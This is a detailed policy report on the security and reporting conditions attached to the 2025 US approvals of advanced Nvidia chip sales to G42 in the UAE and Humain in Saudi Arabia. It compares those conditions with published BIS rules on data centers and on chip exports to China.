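# Security conditions on the 2025 US approvals of AI chip sales to G42 and Humain

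## What the United States approved in November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy advanced American AI chips. Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the most advanced processor that the American chip designer Nvidia then offered. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department has not published the text of those requirements. The United States had previously licensed such chips for the UAE, but for American companies to operate. Members of the two countries' ruling families chair G42 and Humain.

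### Export licences and their conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants export licences and enforces their terms. It works under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The rules cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", which are changes in an item's use or user within the same foreign country. A server that G42 bought for Abu Dhabi could therefore need a new authorization before it went to a buyer in another country or to another company in the UAE.

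An export licence is the government's permission for a particular export to a particular end user, the party that receives and ultimately uses the item. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, which the parties must meet for the export to stay lawful. Conditions matter more for AI chips than for many other goods because a chip in a data center can serve customers anywhere. Two risks, diversion and remote access, recur throughout the debate over the Gulf sales. Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a person, place or use that the US government did not authorize. Remote access is the use of chips over a network without possessing them, for instance by renting them.

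### Why a sale to the Gulf needed a licence

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip and its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and Group D contains those that raise a specific concern. It has five columns: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country can be in several columns at once, as China is in D:5 and others.

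In 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in country groups D:3 and D:4. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), issued by BIS, gives the UAE's groups. The January 2026 text of the country table, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, has two marks for each country, and the columns for the Saudi marks are legible in an older edition, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011). D:4 was the group that mattered for chips, because although it concerns missiles, BIS also uses it to define where its controls on advanced chips apply.

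For a few months in 2025, the groups seemed likely to matter less. In January, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to any destination, with exceptions for favoured destinations, and added a control on the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain advanced AI models. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements.

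The words of the rule outlived the announcement. In June 2026 the government's online edition of its regulations, in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, still contained a licence requirement for advanced chips "to or within any destination worldwide". What changed was enforcement. BIS explained in the Federal Register that it enforces the requirement only for two kinds of sale:

- sales to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in one of two favoured groups, A:5 and A:6;
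- sales to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located.

The restriction on Chinese-headquartered companies dates from November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, so it survived the rule's withdrawal, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

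After the Diffusion Rule ended, exporters still needed a licence to send GB300s to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because both countries were in D:4 and neither was in A:5 or A:6. Under the general standard in the EAR, BIS reviews such applications case by case to decide whether the export could strengthen a country's military in a way that upsets the balance of its region. That gives BIS wide discretion and the bargaining power to ask for conditions. Saudi Arabia remains in Group D, while a July 2026 rule moved the UAE to A:5 and freed G42, for a time, from the need for a licence.

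### Chips moved to China and chips used from China

American worries about the Gulf sales centred on China and took two forms. One was that somebody would divert the chips, either by shipping them on or by selling them to a middleman who would. BIS treated diversion as a problem across the chip trade. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on warning signs and on the checks that companies should make of their customers. The law firm Miller Chevalier summarized this as a package focused on diversion. People familiar with the wider agreements with the two Gulf states told the Bloomberg reporter Hawkins that these include terms against diversion to adversary nations (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

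The other worry is that a Chinese company can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, train an AI model there and take the model home without moving any chips. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other D:5 countries. It warned that selling chips to a foreign data center company may require a licence if the seller knows that the company will train models for Chinese-headquartered parties. The same applies to chips that the data center company already holds and later uses for this purpose.

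This second control applies only if there is "knowledge", a defined term in the EAR, that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. An ordinary commercial rental to a Chinese customer does not clearly meet that test. If the US government wanted to keep Chinese customers off the Gulf chips altogether, it needed another legal tool, and the conditions of an export licence were an obvious one.

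Hawkins reported that some Trump administration officials doubted the risk was under control. They pointed to the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing and the danger that computing equipment or AI systems could end up helping China's military. That concern applied particularly to G42, which had dealt with Chinese companies in the past.

### The two buyers

G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes him as controlling the company. Microsoft, which announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, holds a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42's subsidiaries also work on spacecraft and a national genomics project, among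 other things, but the chips are for its data centers.

The largest of these projects is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, measured by the electrical power it can draw. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for about $30 billion with the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners planned to start operating the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The original plan put the whole campus on one 10-square-mile site, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). After Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf in 2026, Emirati officials began to revise that plan. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the rest to be spread over several locations, some perhaps underground. G42 told Reuters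 that work was progressing as planned.

Humain is much younger than G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the company in May 2025 and owns it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman, according to a survey of the Gulf deals by Pablo Chavez of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (*U.S. AI Statecraft*, 2025). Humain wants to provide everything from data centers to an Arabic-language chatbot, and Chavez reports that it plans to build 6.6 gigawatts of computing capacity. In September 2026, the company was still pursuing more than 6 gigawatts despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

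The operator of the machines differs from project to project, which affects whom the US government can hold to a promise. Humain and Nvidia are building what they call AI factories, which Humain will run. The first was to hold 18,000 GB300s. In a separate "AI Zone" in Riyadh, Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company, will deploy and manage the chips. Humain is also planning a data center of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, the American developer of the Grok models. Chavez expected G42 to own the buildings at Stargate UAE and American firms to run the main AI systems inside them, but noted in October 2025 that operating details were still pending.

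G42 told Semafor that it would use its 35,000 chips to process data for large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and users in energy, health care and geospatial analysis (*Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025). Because these customers are outside G42, remote access would be a practical issue from the first day.

### From the May agreements to the first deliveries

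The approvals grew out of President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. On 15 May he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the two governments set up a framework called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). In exchange for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States. Humain and Nvidia announced a commercial partnership the same month, but as late as October Chavez could find no public government-to-government framework for Saudi Arabia like the Emirati one. By 19 November Commerce was citing AI partnership agreements with both countries.

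The May announcements alone did not lead to any chip shipments. Months of negotiation over China and money followed. In early October, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first Nvidia licences under the Emirati agreement. An American official said the approval came once the UAE had made concrete plans to invest the same amount in the United States, according to The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025).

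These autumn licences did not include G42. They covered chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported, and Hawkins named Microsoft and Oracle among the companies that BIS approved. Microsoft already had more than 21,000 advanced Nvidia chips in the country under licences from the Biden years, as Fortune (2025) reported in November.

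The decision of 19 November therefore changed who could hold the chips. It came in the week of the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington and gave G42 and Humain the same ceiling, although their projects and their governments' agreements with the United States differed. Commerce added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. It is unclear from this wording whether every detail was settled at the time of the announcement.

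Humain received chips first. On 29 December 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced on LinkedIn that a first shipment of Nvidia's latest chips had arrived, but did not say how many. He said the company would try to have them running before the new year (Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025)).

G42 waited longer, and the exact date of its first delivery is not public. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told Bloomberg to expect chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras "within the next few months", according to the headline in Ben's Bites' *G42 CEO Peng Xiao says AI chip shipments from Nvidia*. On 8 May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips has been delivered" (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)). He did not name the recipient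 in the remarks The National quoted.

The recipient was probably G42. Microsoft's Nvidia chips had been in the UAE for years, so the ambassador cannot have meant that these were the first in the country. Ata's *Al Otaiba*, in Gulf News, reports that the ambassador also tied the batch to the export approval of the previous November and to the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 leads. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* also links the shipment to projects of G42 and Stargate UAE. G42's first chips under the approval therefore probably arrived by 8 May 2026, more than four months after Humain's.

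### How much computing power 35,000 chips represent

Commerce capped total computing power, using the GB300 as the unit. "The equivalent of" means that, instead of GB300s, a company could buy more chips of a weaker model or fewer of a stronger one, up to the same total. This helps G42, which expected hardware from several makers. Commerce did not publish the formula for converting one chip into another, so an outsider who counted the chips in a G42 building could not be sure how much of the allowance the company had used.

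Commerce published no price, but each company's approved chips are worth about $1 billion by one estimate, or a little under $29,000 per chip. The $1 billion is small compared with the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, a figure Nellis cited for Reuters when the partners launched Stargate UAE. If Commerce counted chips the same way, 35,000 of them would fill about 486 servers and draw about 68 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. That is roughly a third of the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE and less than 2 percent of the planned campus. Humain added a similar amount to its plans with Nvidia in a single expansion in October 2026, which was for 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia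 deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

The allowance looks smaller still beside the numbers that the governments and companies have discussed.

| Plan or reported limit | Number of chips | 35,000 as a share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's expected part of the UAE limit, per year | 100,000 | 35% | Chavez |
| Amazon's AI Zone with Humain in Riyadh | up to 150,000 | 23% | Saudi Gazette |
| Limit for the whole UAE, per year | up to 500,000 | 7% | Chavez; Tom's Hardware |
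| Humain's plan with Nvidia, over three years | up to 600,000 | 6% | Saudi Gazette |

None of the larger figures is a licensed amount. The 500,000 figure comes from press reports of a preliminary agreement between the two governments, and Chavez cautions that the agreement's duration and final quantity were uncertain. Each year, a fifth of the chips would reportedly go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. The 600,000 figure is Humain's own target for Nvidia "infrastructure units". Some of those units may never go to Saudi Arabia, because Humain is also building in the United States, where it needs no export licence.

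Even with those cautions, the November approvals were a first batch. They allowed Humain nearly twice the 18,000 chips it had announced in May, and G42 about a third of what it hoped to receive each year. Two days after the announcement, G42's Talal Al Kaissi, who had negotiated with the Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus would need "a lot more" chips. As long as each further batch needed a licence, wanting more chips gave both companies a reason to comply with the conditions on the first, because BIS could weigh their conduct before approving the next.

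## What is known of the conditions, and what published rules suggest

In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed that G42 and Humain must meet security and reporting requirements, and that BIS intends to check compliance "on an ongoing basis". It did not specify who may use the chips, what the reports must contain, whether American officials may enter the data centers, or what would happen if either company violated the requirements.

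It is also unclear whether the two companies have the same terms. Commerce described both companies' conditions with the same phrase, but BIS could have set different conditions for G42, which already ran supercomputers, and Humain, which was six months old.

### What officials and the companies disclosed

Hawkins reports that Bloomberg's sources, who knew about the agreements, "declined to elaborate" on the security terms of the two approvals. They did describe terms against diversion, but those belong to the wider agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS may or may not have repeated them in the licences.

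Both companies had made promises about Chinese technology before the approvals. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, which cleared the way for its partnership with Microsoft in 2024. Around that time it also told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. BIS could have written these promises into the licences, which would have made breaking them a violation of US export rules, but Hawkins presents them only as promises.

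Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in early November 2025 that the company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to get its own approvals for chips in the UAE. BIS probably asked at least as much of G42 as of an American company, but Smith's remark does not show what the conditions were.

G42 offered the most detail. In a press release on 20 November, G42 (2025) said that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), its own set of physical, personnel and computer security controls, would govern the deployment of the chips. It called the RTE "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, but did not name the guidelines or say who gave the approval. BIS may have reviewed the RTE and accepted it as G42's way of meeting the licence conditions. The phrase could also mean something weaker, such as that G42 built the RTE to fit guidance BIS had already published. Commerce's statement does not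 mention the RTE.

The same release attributes the licensing to a "common operating picture" that the two countries jointly developed. G42 uses this term for a planned system that would show authorities where its US chips are and how they are used. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, added that the company would continue to match in the United States what it builds in the UAE. That promise concerns investment, whereas Commerce named only security and reporting as conditions.

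Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote on LinkedIn that his company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips. The post, as quoted in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*, mentions no conditions. The word "full" seems inconsistent with Commerce's statement that BIS was still engaging with the companies, unless BIS had issued the licences and left some details for later. The November 2025 announcements therefore give outsiders less information about Humain's conditions than about G42's. For Humain, they include the pledge about Huawei but no named security framework like the RTE.

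### Why the licence terms are secret

Every export licence is confidential by default under US law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, requires the government to withhold information it obtains in connection with a licence and exempts that information from Freedom of Information Act requests (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)). The protected material includes the application and the licence itself. The Secretary of Commerce may release it only after determining that the release is in the national interest.

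The clause also protects the reports companies must file, evidence from investigations, and information the government obtains in connection with international agreements. If G42 or Humain filed a late or inaccurate report, the public might not learn of it. A long period without news of a violation is therefore only weak evidence that the companies are complying.

The traditional reason for this secrecy is commercial. Under an earlier export law, Commerce refused to tell a requester named Lessner even who held licences. According to the court record on Justia, its general counsel argued that Commerce had obtained the information under assurances of confidentiality and that the names could help reveal competitively significant information. Commerce was unusually open by that standard in November 2025, when it published both buyers' names and the size of their allowance.

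Commercial confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold prices and customer lists than to withhold security rules. Some security details could be withheld for a separate reason, since a smuggler could use an exact inspection schedule. Neither reason obviously applies to general standards, such as who must approve a new customer or how often a company must count its chips. BIS has published such standards for other foreign data centers, and the Secretary could also release those for G42 and Humain.

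Congress has better access than the public. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to give a committee with jurisdiction access to export control information, including licence applications and required reports, if the committee's chairman or ranking minority member asks. The ranking member is the committee's most senior member from the minority party, so the minority can request this information without the majority's agreement. The clause does not give individual members the same right, and it sets no deadline for Commerce to respond.

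A committee that obtains the terms may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence, and neither may its members, unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A ranking member could therefore read the conditions on the Gulf chips but be unable to quote them in public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, can also obtain such information, but its staff may disclose confidential submissions only to Congress.

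### The fullest published model

The Gulf licences are secret, but BIS has published detailed requirements for foreign data centers that want advanced American chips. It wrote them for the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme, which began in October 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS vets a data center operator in advance, and American exporters can then ship to it under a general authorization instead of a licence for each export. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security measures. The host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

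The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the programme in January 2025. It created "universal" VEUs, which could use their status in many countries, and "national" VEUs. National status required an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement.

BIS set out the criteria in 19 numbered paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Commerce's statement on G42 and Humain does not mention them, and none is known to be a term of either licence. The criteria date from ten months before the Gulf approvals and are evidence of what BIS then thought it could ask of a foreign operator.

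#### Ownership and military ties

An operator had to have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, as defined in the EAR. This requirement also applied to its parent companies, subsidiaries and staff in their professional roles, and joint research counted as a tie. G42 might have had difficulty meeting it, because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

A separate paragraph covered influence from Macau, China and the other arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. BIS would assess the operator's owners and managers using factors from the manual for American contractors that handle classified information. It would also consider the operator's finances and any record of unauthorized technology transfers. The operator had to report shares or debts held by companies from these places, except for very small stakes in some listed companies. It also had to tell the US government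 about joint ventures with them.

#### Customers and uses

An operator could not transfer the chips themselves to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau without permission from BIS. It also had to ensure that nobody used them for prohibited military or intelligence purposes, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. These rules did not ban all business with Chinese customers.

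The criteria for remote access distinguished between training a model and running one. Without BIS's permission, an operator could not train the most advanced closed models outside a list of favoured countries, or rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside those countries. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, was allowed if it used no more than 25 percent of the number of operations in the original training. The criteria did not prohibit renting out chips for inference, the running of a finished model. A Chinese company could therefore have lawfully rented chips from a VEU for inference, unless it was a prohibited user for some other reason.

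#### Physical and computer security

The data centers had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level at which the US government certifies cloud services for its own agencies. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year, and BIS could see the result. The server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

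Other requirements protected the models on the machines. The operator had to keep usage logs and store the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated devices. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that could expose the weights. If somebody could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. A steady leak of about 63 kilobytes per second would extract one terabyte of weights in six months.

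#### Staff screening

Operators had to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. They could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a D:5 country or Macau, or for parties on US sanctions lists. Former employees of ordinary companies headquartered in those places were not excluded, but operators had to check further for continuing ties. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

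#### Supply chain

An operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The same applied to equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, which includes Huawei's. G42's and Humain's promises about Huawei partly overlap with this requirement.

Chip shipments required a security plan, with approved carriers, a documented chain of custody and an inventory on arrival. The operator had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. It also had to dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that BIS could verify.

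#### Reports and on-site reviews

The operator had to report to BIS every 1 February and 1 August on its chips at each facility. Each report covered the chips the operator had bought, transferred and installed, its total computing power, and any chips lost through failure, damage, relocation or resale. The operator also had to keep its records for five years and notify BIS if it failed to meet any requirement.

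The criteria let BIS check these accounts. Operators had to hand over records on request, including during an end-use check, and cooperate with audits of their facilities. An operator that broke the terms could lose its VEU status in one country or worldwide. BIS could also deny it further chips or export licences, and the operator could face other penalties under US law.

### How far the criteria can guide a guess

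Some of these requirements would suit almost any large chip sale. Whatever the administration's wider policy, BIS could monitor G42 or Humain more easily if the companies had to count chips by site, record losses and open their records to inspection. These requirements also fit the two categories that Commerce named, security and reporting. The licences probably contain something similar, though not necessarily the same intervals or technical standards.

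Other criteria, most clearly the limits on training, depended on a policy that the Trump administration rejected. Neither Gulf country was in the group of close allies that the Diffusion Rule favoured, so an operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would have needed BIS's permission to train any covered model. Commerce had dismissed the policies behind the rule as "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It would be odd for the department to copy the rule's training limits into a deal that it promoted as a way to spread American AI.

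When Commerce approved the Gulf sales, the criteria were part of the Diffusion Rule, which was unenforced but remained legally in effect, as GAO confirmed in May 2026. But according to JD Supra, the paragraphs on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel were not due to take effect until 15 January 2026, almost two months after the approvals.

The January 2025 criteria are probably no longer in force. They were still in the regulations on 26 August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. But on 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as removing "most of" the rule.

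The fate of the Data Center VEU programme as a whole is less certain, because it began before the Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS removed the whole data center framework, but this is an investment newsletter and a weak basis for a legal conclusion. BIS was still using the separate, older VEU programme for other kinds of facilities at the end of 2025, when it removed three Chinese facilities from the list of approved recipients, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

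The repeal may make little difference to G42 and Humain. If BIS included any of the criteria in their licences, those terms would bind the companies through the licences, and the repeal would not by itself remove them.

### The conditions printed for H200 sales to China

Eight weeks after the Gulf approvals, BIS published conditions for exporting some AI chips to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, which is older and weaker than the GB300, and chips with similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny license applications for these exports. Under the new rule, it considers them case by case if the exporter supplies certain certifications and supporting information.

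Several of these concern the buyer and its customers. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that prohibited parties will not get remote access;
- obtain the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which are its checks on who its customers are, and send a description to BIS;
- list the intended remote customers that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based there;
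- verify that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
- describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

The remaining conditions protect American supply and limit what China receives. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders from customers in the United States. For each product, the total computing power it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Before each export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared.

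These last conditions would be less useful in the Gulf. Commerce approved Nvidia's most advanced chip for G42 and Humain, so a laboratory would have no lower performance limit to test for, and Commerce had already capped each company's total. The checks on customers and remote users are more relevant, because G42 and Humain also want to sell computing power to others. BIS demanded those checks in the same winter, which makes it more likely that the agency asked the Gulf companies for something similar.

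BIS can add terms to the published H200 conditions when it grants a licence, and the exporter may object to the added terms. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as telling a hearing that the H200 licence terms were "very detailed" and that Commerce had worked them out with the State Department. Reuters had reported the week before that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions, including the customer checks. If the H200 licence terms went beyond a published rule and were open to dispute, outsiders have even less chance of reconstructing the Gulf terms, which have no published rule.

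The H200 rule and the VEU criteria also differ, so any guess about the Gulf licences depends on which is taken as the model. The VEU criteria include chip counts twice a year and facility audits. The H200 rule relies on information that the exporter provides before shipment, which BIS will "routinely confirm" by whatever methods it chooses. The VEU criteria restrict advanced training by Chinese customers but permit inference, while the H200 rule requires the exporter to disclose all intended Chinese renters and excludes military and other prohibited ones. Neither model supports a confident claim that the Gulf licences ban every Chinese customer.

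The export rules give another reason to expect some condition on remote use. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. In November 2025, therefore, only the licences or the agreements with the two governments could have stopped ordinary Chinese customers from using the Gulf chips remotely.

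The November 2026 rule changed that by requiring a licence when a data center anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. This equals about 570 chips at the upper limit of the H200 rule. The restriction applies in the Gulf regardless of the terms of the November 2025 licences, so it is a published safeguard but not evidence of those terms.

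### The evidence for each kind of safeguard

The evidence for the known and suspected conditions falls into three grades. "Stated" means the US government has announced the condition for these approvals. "Claimed" means the information comes from one of the companies. "Inferred" means BIS has asked for something similar under another published rule, so the licences might contain it.

| Part | Possible safeguard | Grade | Basis |
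|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Security requirements, with no details | Stated | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Access | The RTE governs how G42 deploys the chips | Claimed | G42 |
| Access | Humain does not buy Huawei equipment | Claimed | Humain's pledge, reported by Hawkins |
| Access | Checks on customers and remote users | Inferred | BIS's VEU criteria; BIS's H200 rule |
| Access | Screening of data center staff | Inferred | BIS's VEU criteria |
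| Reporting | Reporting requirements, with no details | Stated | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Reporting | A common operating picture for US and UAE authorities | Claimed | G42 |
| Reporting | Regular chip counts and notice of losses | Inferred | BIS's VEU criteria |
| Inspection | Continuing monitoring by BIS, with no method given | Stated | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Inspection | Audits of records and facilities | Inferred | BIS's VEU criteria |
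| Penalties | Approval depends on meeting the requirements | Stated | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Penalties | Loss of the approval or refusal of later licences | Inferred | BIS's VEU criteria |

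## Who may enter the data centers and use the chips

Someone could misuse a chip in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh by physically reaching it, logging in as an administrator of its server, or renting time on it as a customer. The licence terms on these three kinds of access are secret. However, G42 has outlined its own controls, and a published US rule has covered large rentals to Chinese companies since 19 November 2026.

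### The controls that G42 describes

In November 2025 G42 said its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) was approved under BIS guidelines, but Commerce's announcement does not include that claim. In a separate announcement about its planned common operating picture, G42 said it had developed the RTE in close coordination with the US and UAE governments and "under the guidance of" both. This is a weaker claim, because officials can guide a company's design without approving the finished system.

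According to the same announcement, the RTE has staff screening, authorization procedures, continuous monitoring, controls on physical and computer access, and ways of keeping regulated uses separate. G42 says the controls align with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. Organizations choose controls from the catalogue to suit their risks, and G42 does not say which ones it chose or whether an outside assessor checked them. The VEU criteria would have required an outside assessment every year.

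Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives more concrete details of what are probably the same controls, though it does not use the name RTE. In October 2025, before Commerce approved the sale, a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security frameworks "to meet and exceed license conditions". The spokesperson therefore probably meant the conditions of earlier licences or those that G42 expected.

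G42 now offers its secure systems to reassure Washington, but Semafor reports that it began building them partly to keep data out of the reach of foreign governments, including the US. The US Cloud Act of 2018 required American technology companies to hand over customer data under subpoena in criminal investigations, even if they stored it abroad, and China enacted similar laws. The UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control of its own data.

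### Physical entry

Doors, guards and screening have to stop thieves from carrying chips away and stop workers or visitors from tampering with servers, for example by attaching a device that copies data. Semafor reports that G42 keeps its data centers locked down, thoroughly screens workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there.

The bar on Chinese nationals is easy to apply, but nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. The bar excludes a Chinese engineer who has never worked for the state, but not an engineer of another nationality whom Chinese intelligence has recruited and whom only good screening would catch. The VEU criteria covered a person's past employers rather than nationality. G42 may also check past employers, but it has not published its screening procedure. The reported bar concerns jobs at the site, so it would not by itself keep out Chinese visitors or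 stop a Chinese company from using the chips from abroad.

In late 2024 a group of American scholars toured a data center of G42 and Microsoft. Four of them described the trip in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told them that the security controls matched typical US commercial standards. The scholars found no evidence against this, but they doubted whether commercial-grade security, in either country, would be enough as AI improves and state-sponsored attackers adapt. They did not audit the site, and their visit took place about a year before Commerce approved G42's purchase. G42 now makes a stronger claim for the RTE, which it calls the "gold standard."

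Even excellent entry controls protect mainly against outsiders and disloyal employees, because the guards answer to the operator. If the operator's leadership decided to move chips or admit a forbidden visitor, BIS would have to find out some other way.

Who controls entry to Humain's sites may depend on the project. In the Riyadh AI Zone, Amazon could limit how many Humain employees touch the chips. At the AI factories that Humain runs itself, the US government has to rely on Humain's own staff and procedures.

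### Administrator access

Administrators configure servers, create accounts and assign computing power to customers, usually without entering the server hall. A dishonest administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's password, could give a forbidden user access to the chips and delete the record. They might also copy a customer's AI model. CSIS warns that hosting model weights abroad increases the risk of theft, particularly if the data center is poorly secured. American developers therefore have an interest in these controls even if no Chinese customer rents a chip.

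Semafor reports that G42 physically separates its computing equipment from all other systems, including the security cameras and the cooling. Cameras and cooling controllers are small computers, and without this separation, an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it to reach the servers.

G42 also uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for testing encryption products. The standard has four levels, and Semafor does not report which one G42 meets. Encryption protects data from a thief who copies it without the key, but gives less protection against an administrator who controls the keys or the machine the customer is using.

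G42 has publicly described its controls on administrators only in very general terms. It mentions "strict authorization protocols" and logging, but does not disclose how many people hold the highest privileges, whether they can log in from outside the UAE, or whether a second person must approve sensitive changes. Logs are useful only if the administrators cannot alter them and someone independent reads them, and G42 has not explained how it ensures either.

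### From Microsoft's machines to G42's own

Under the earlier arrangement between the US and the UAE, an American company held much of this control. When Microsoft and G42 announced their $1.5 billion deal in April 2024, they said a binding agreement backed it and gave both governments assurances about security and responsible use. The two countries' presidents met that September and concluded a wider agreement on AI cooperation. CSIS reports that in late 2024 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's H100 chips to a facility that Microsoft operated in the UAE.

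Semafor reports instead that G42 itself secured licences to buy Nvidia chips during the same period. The two accounts may refer to different licences, or to different parties in one transaction. If Microsoft operated the machines, as CSIS reports, BIS could hold an American company responsible for the administrators.

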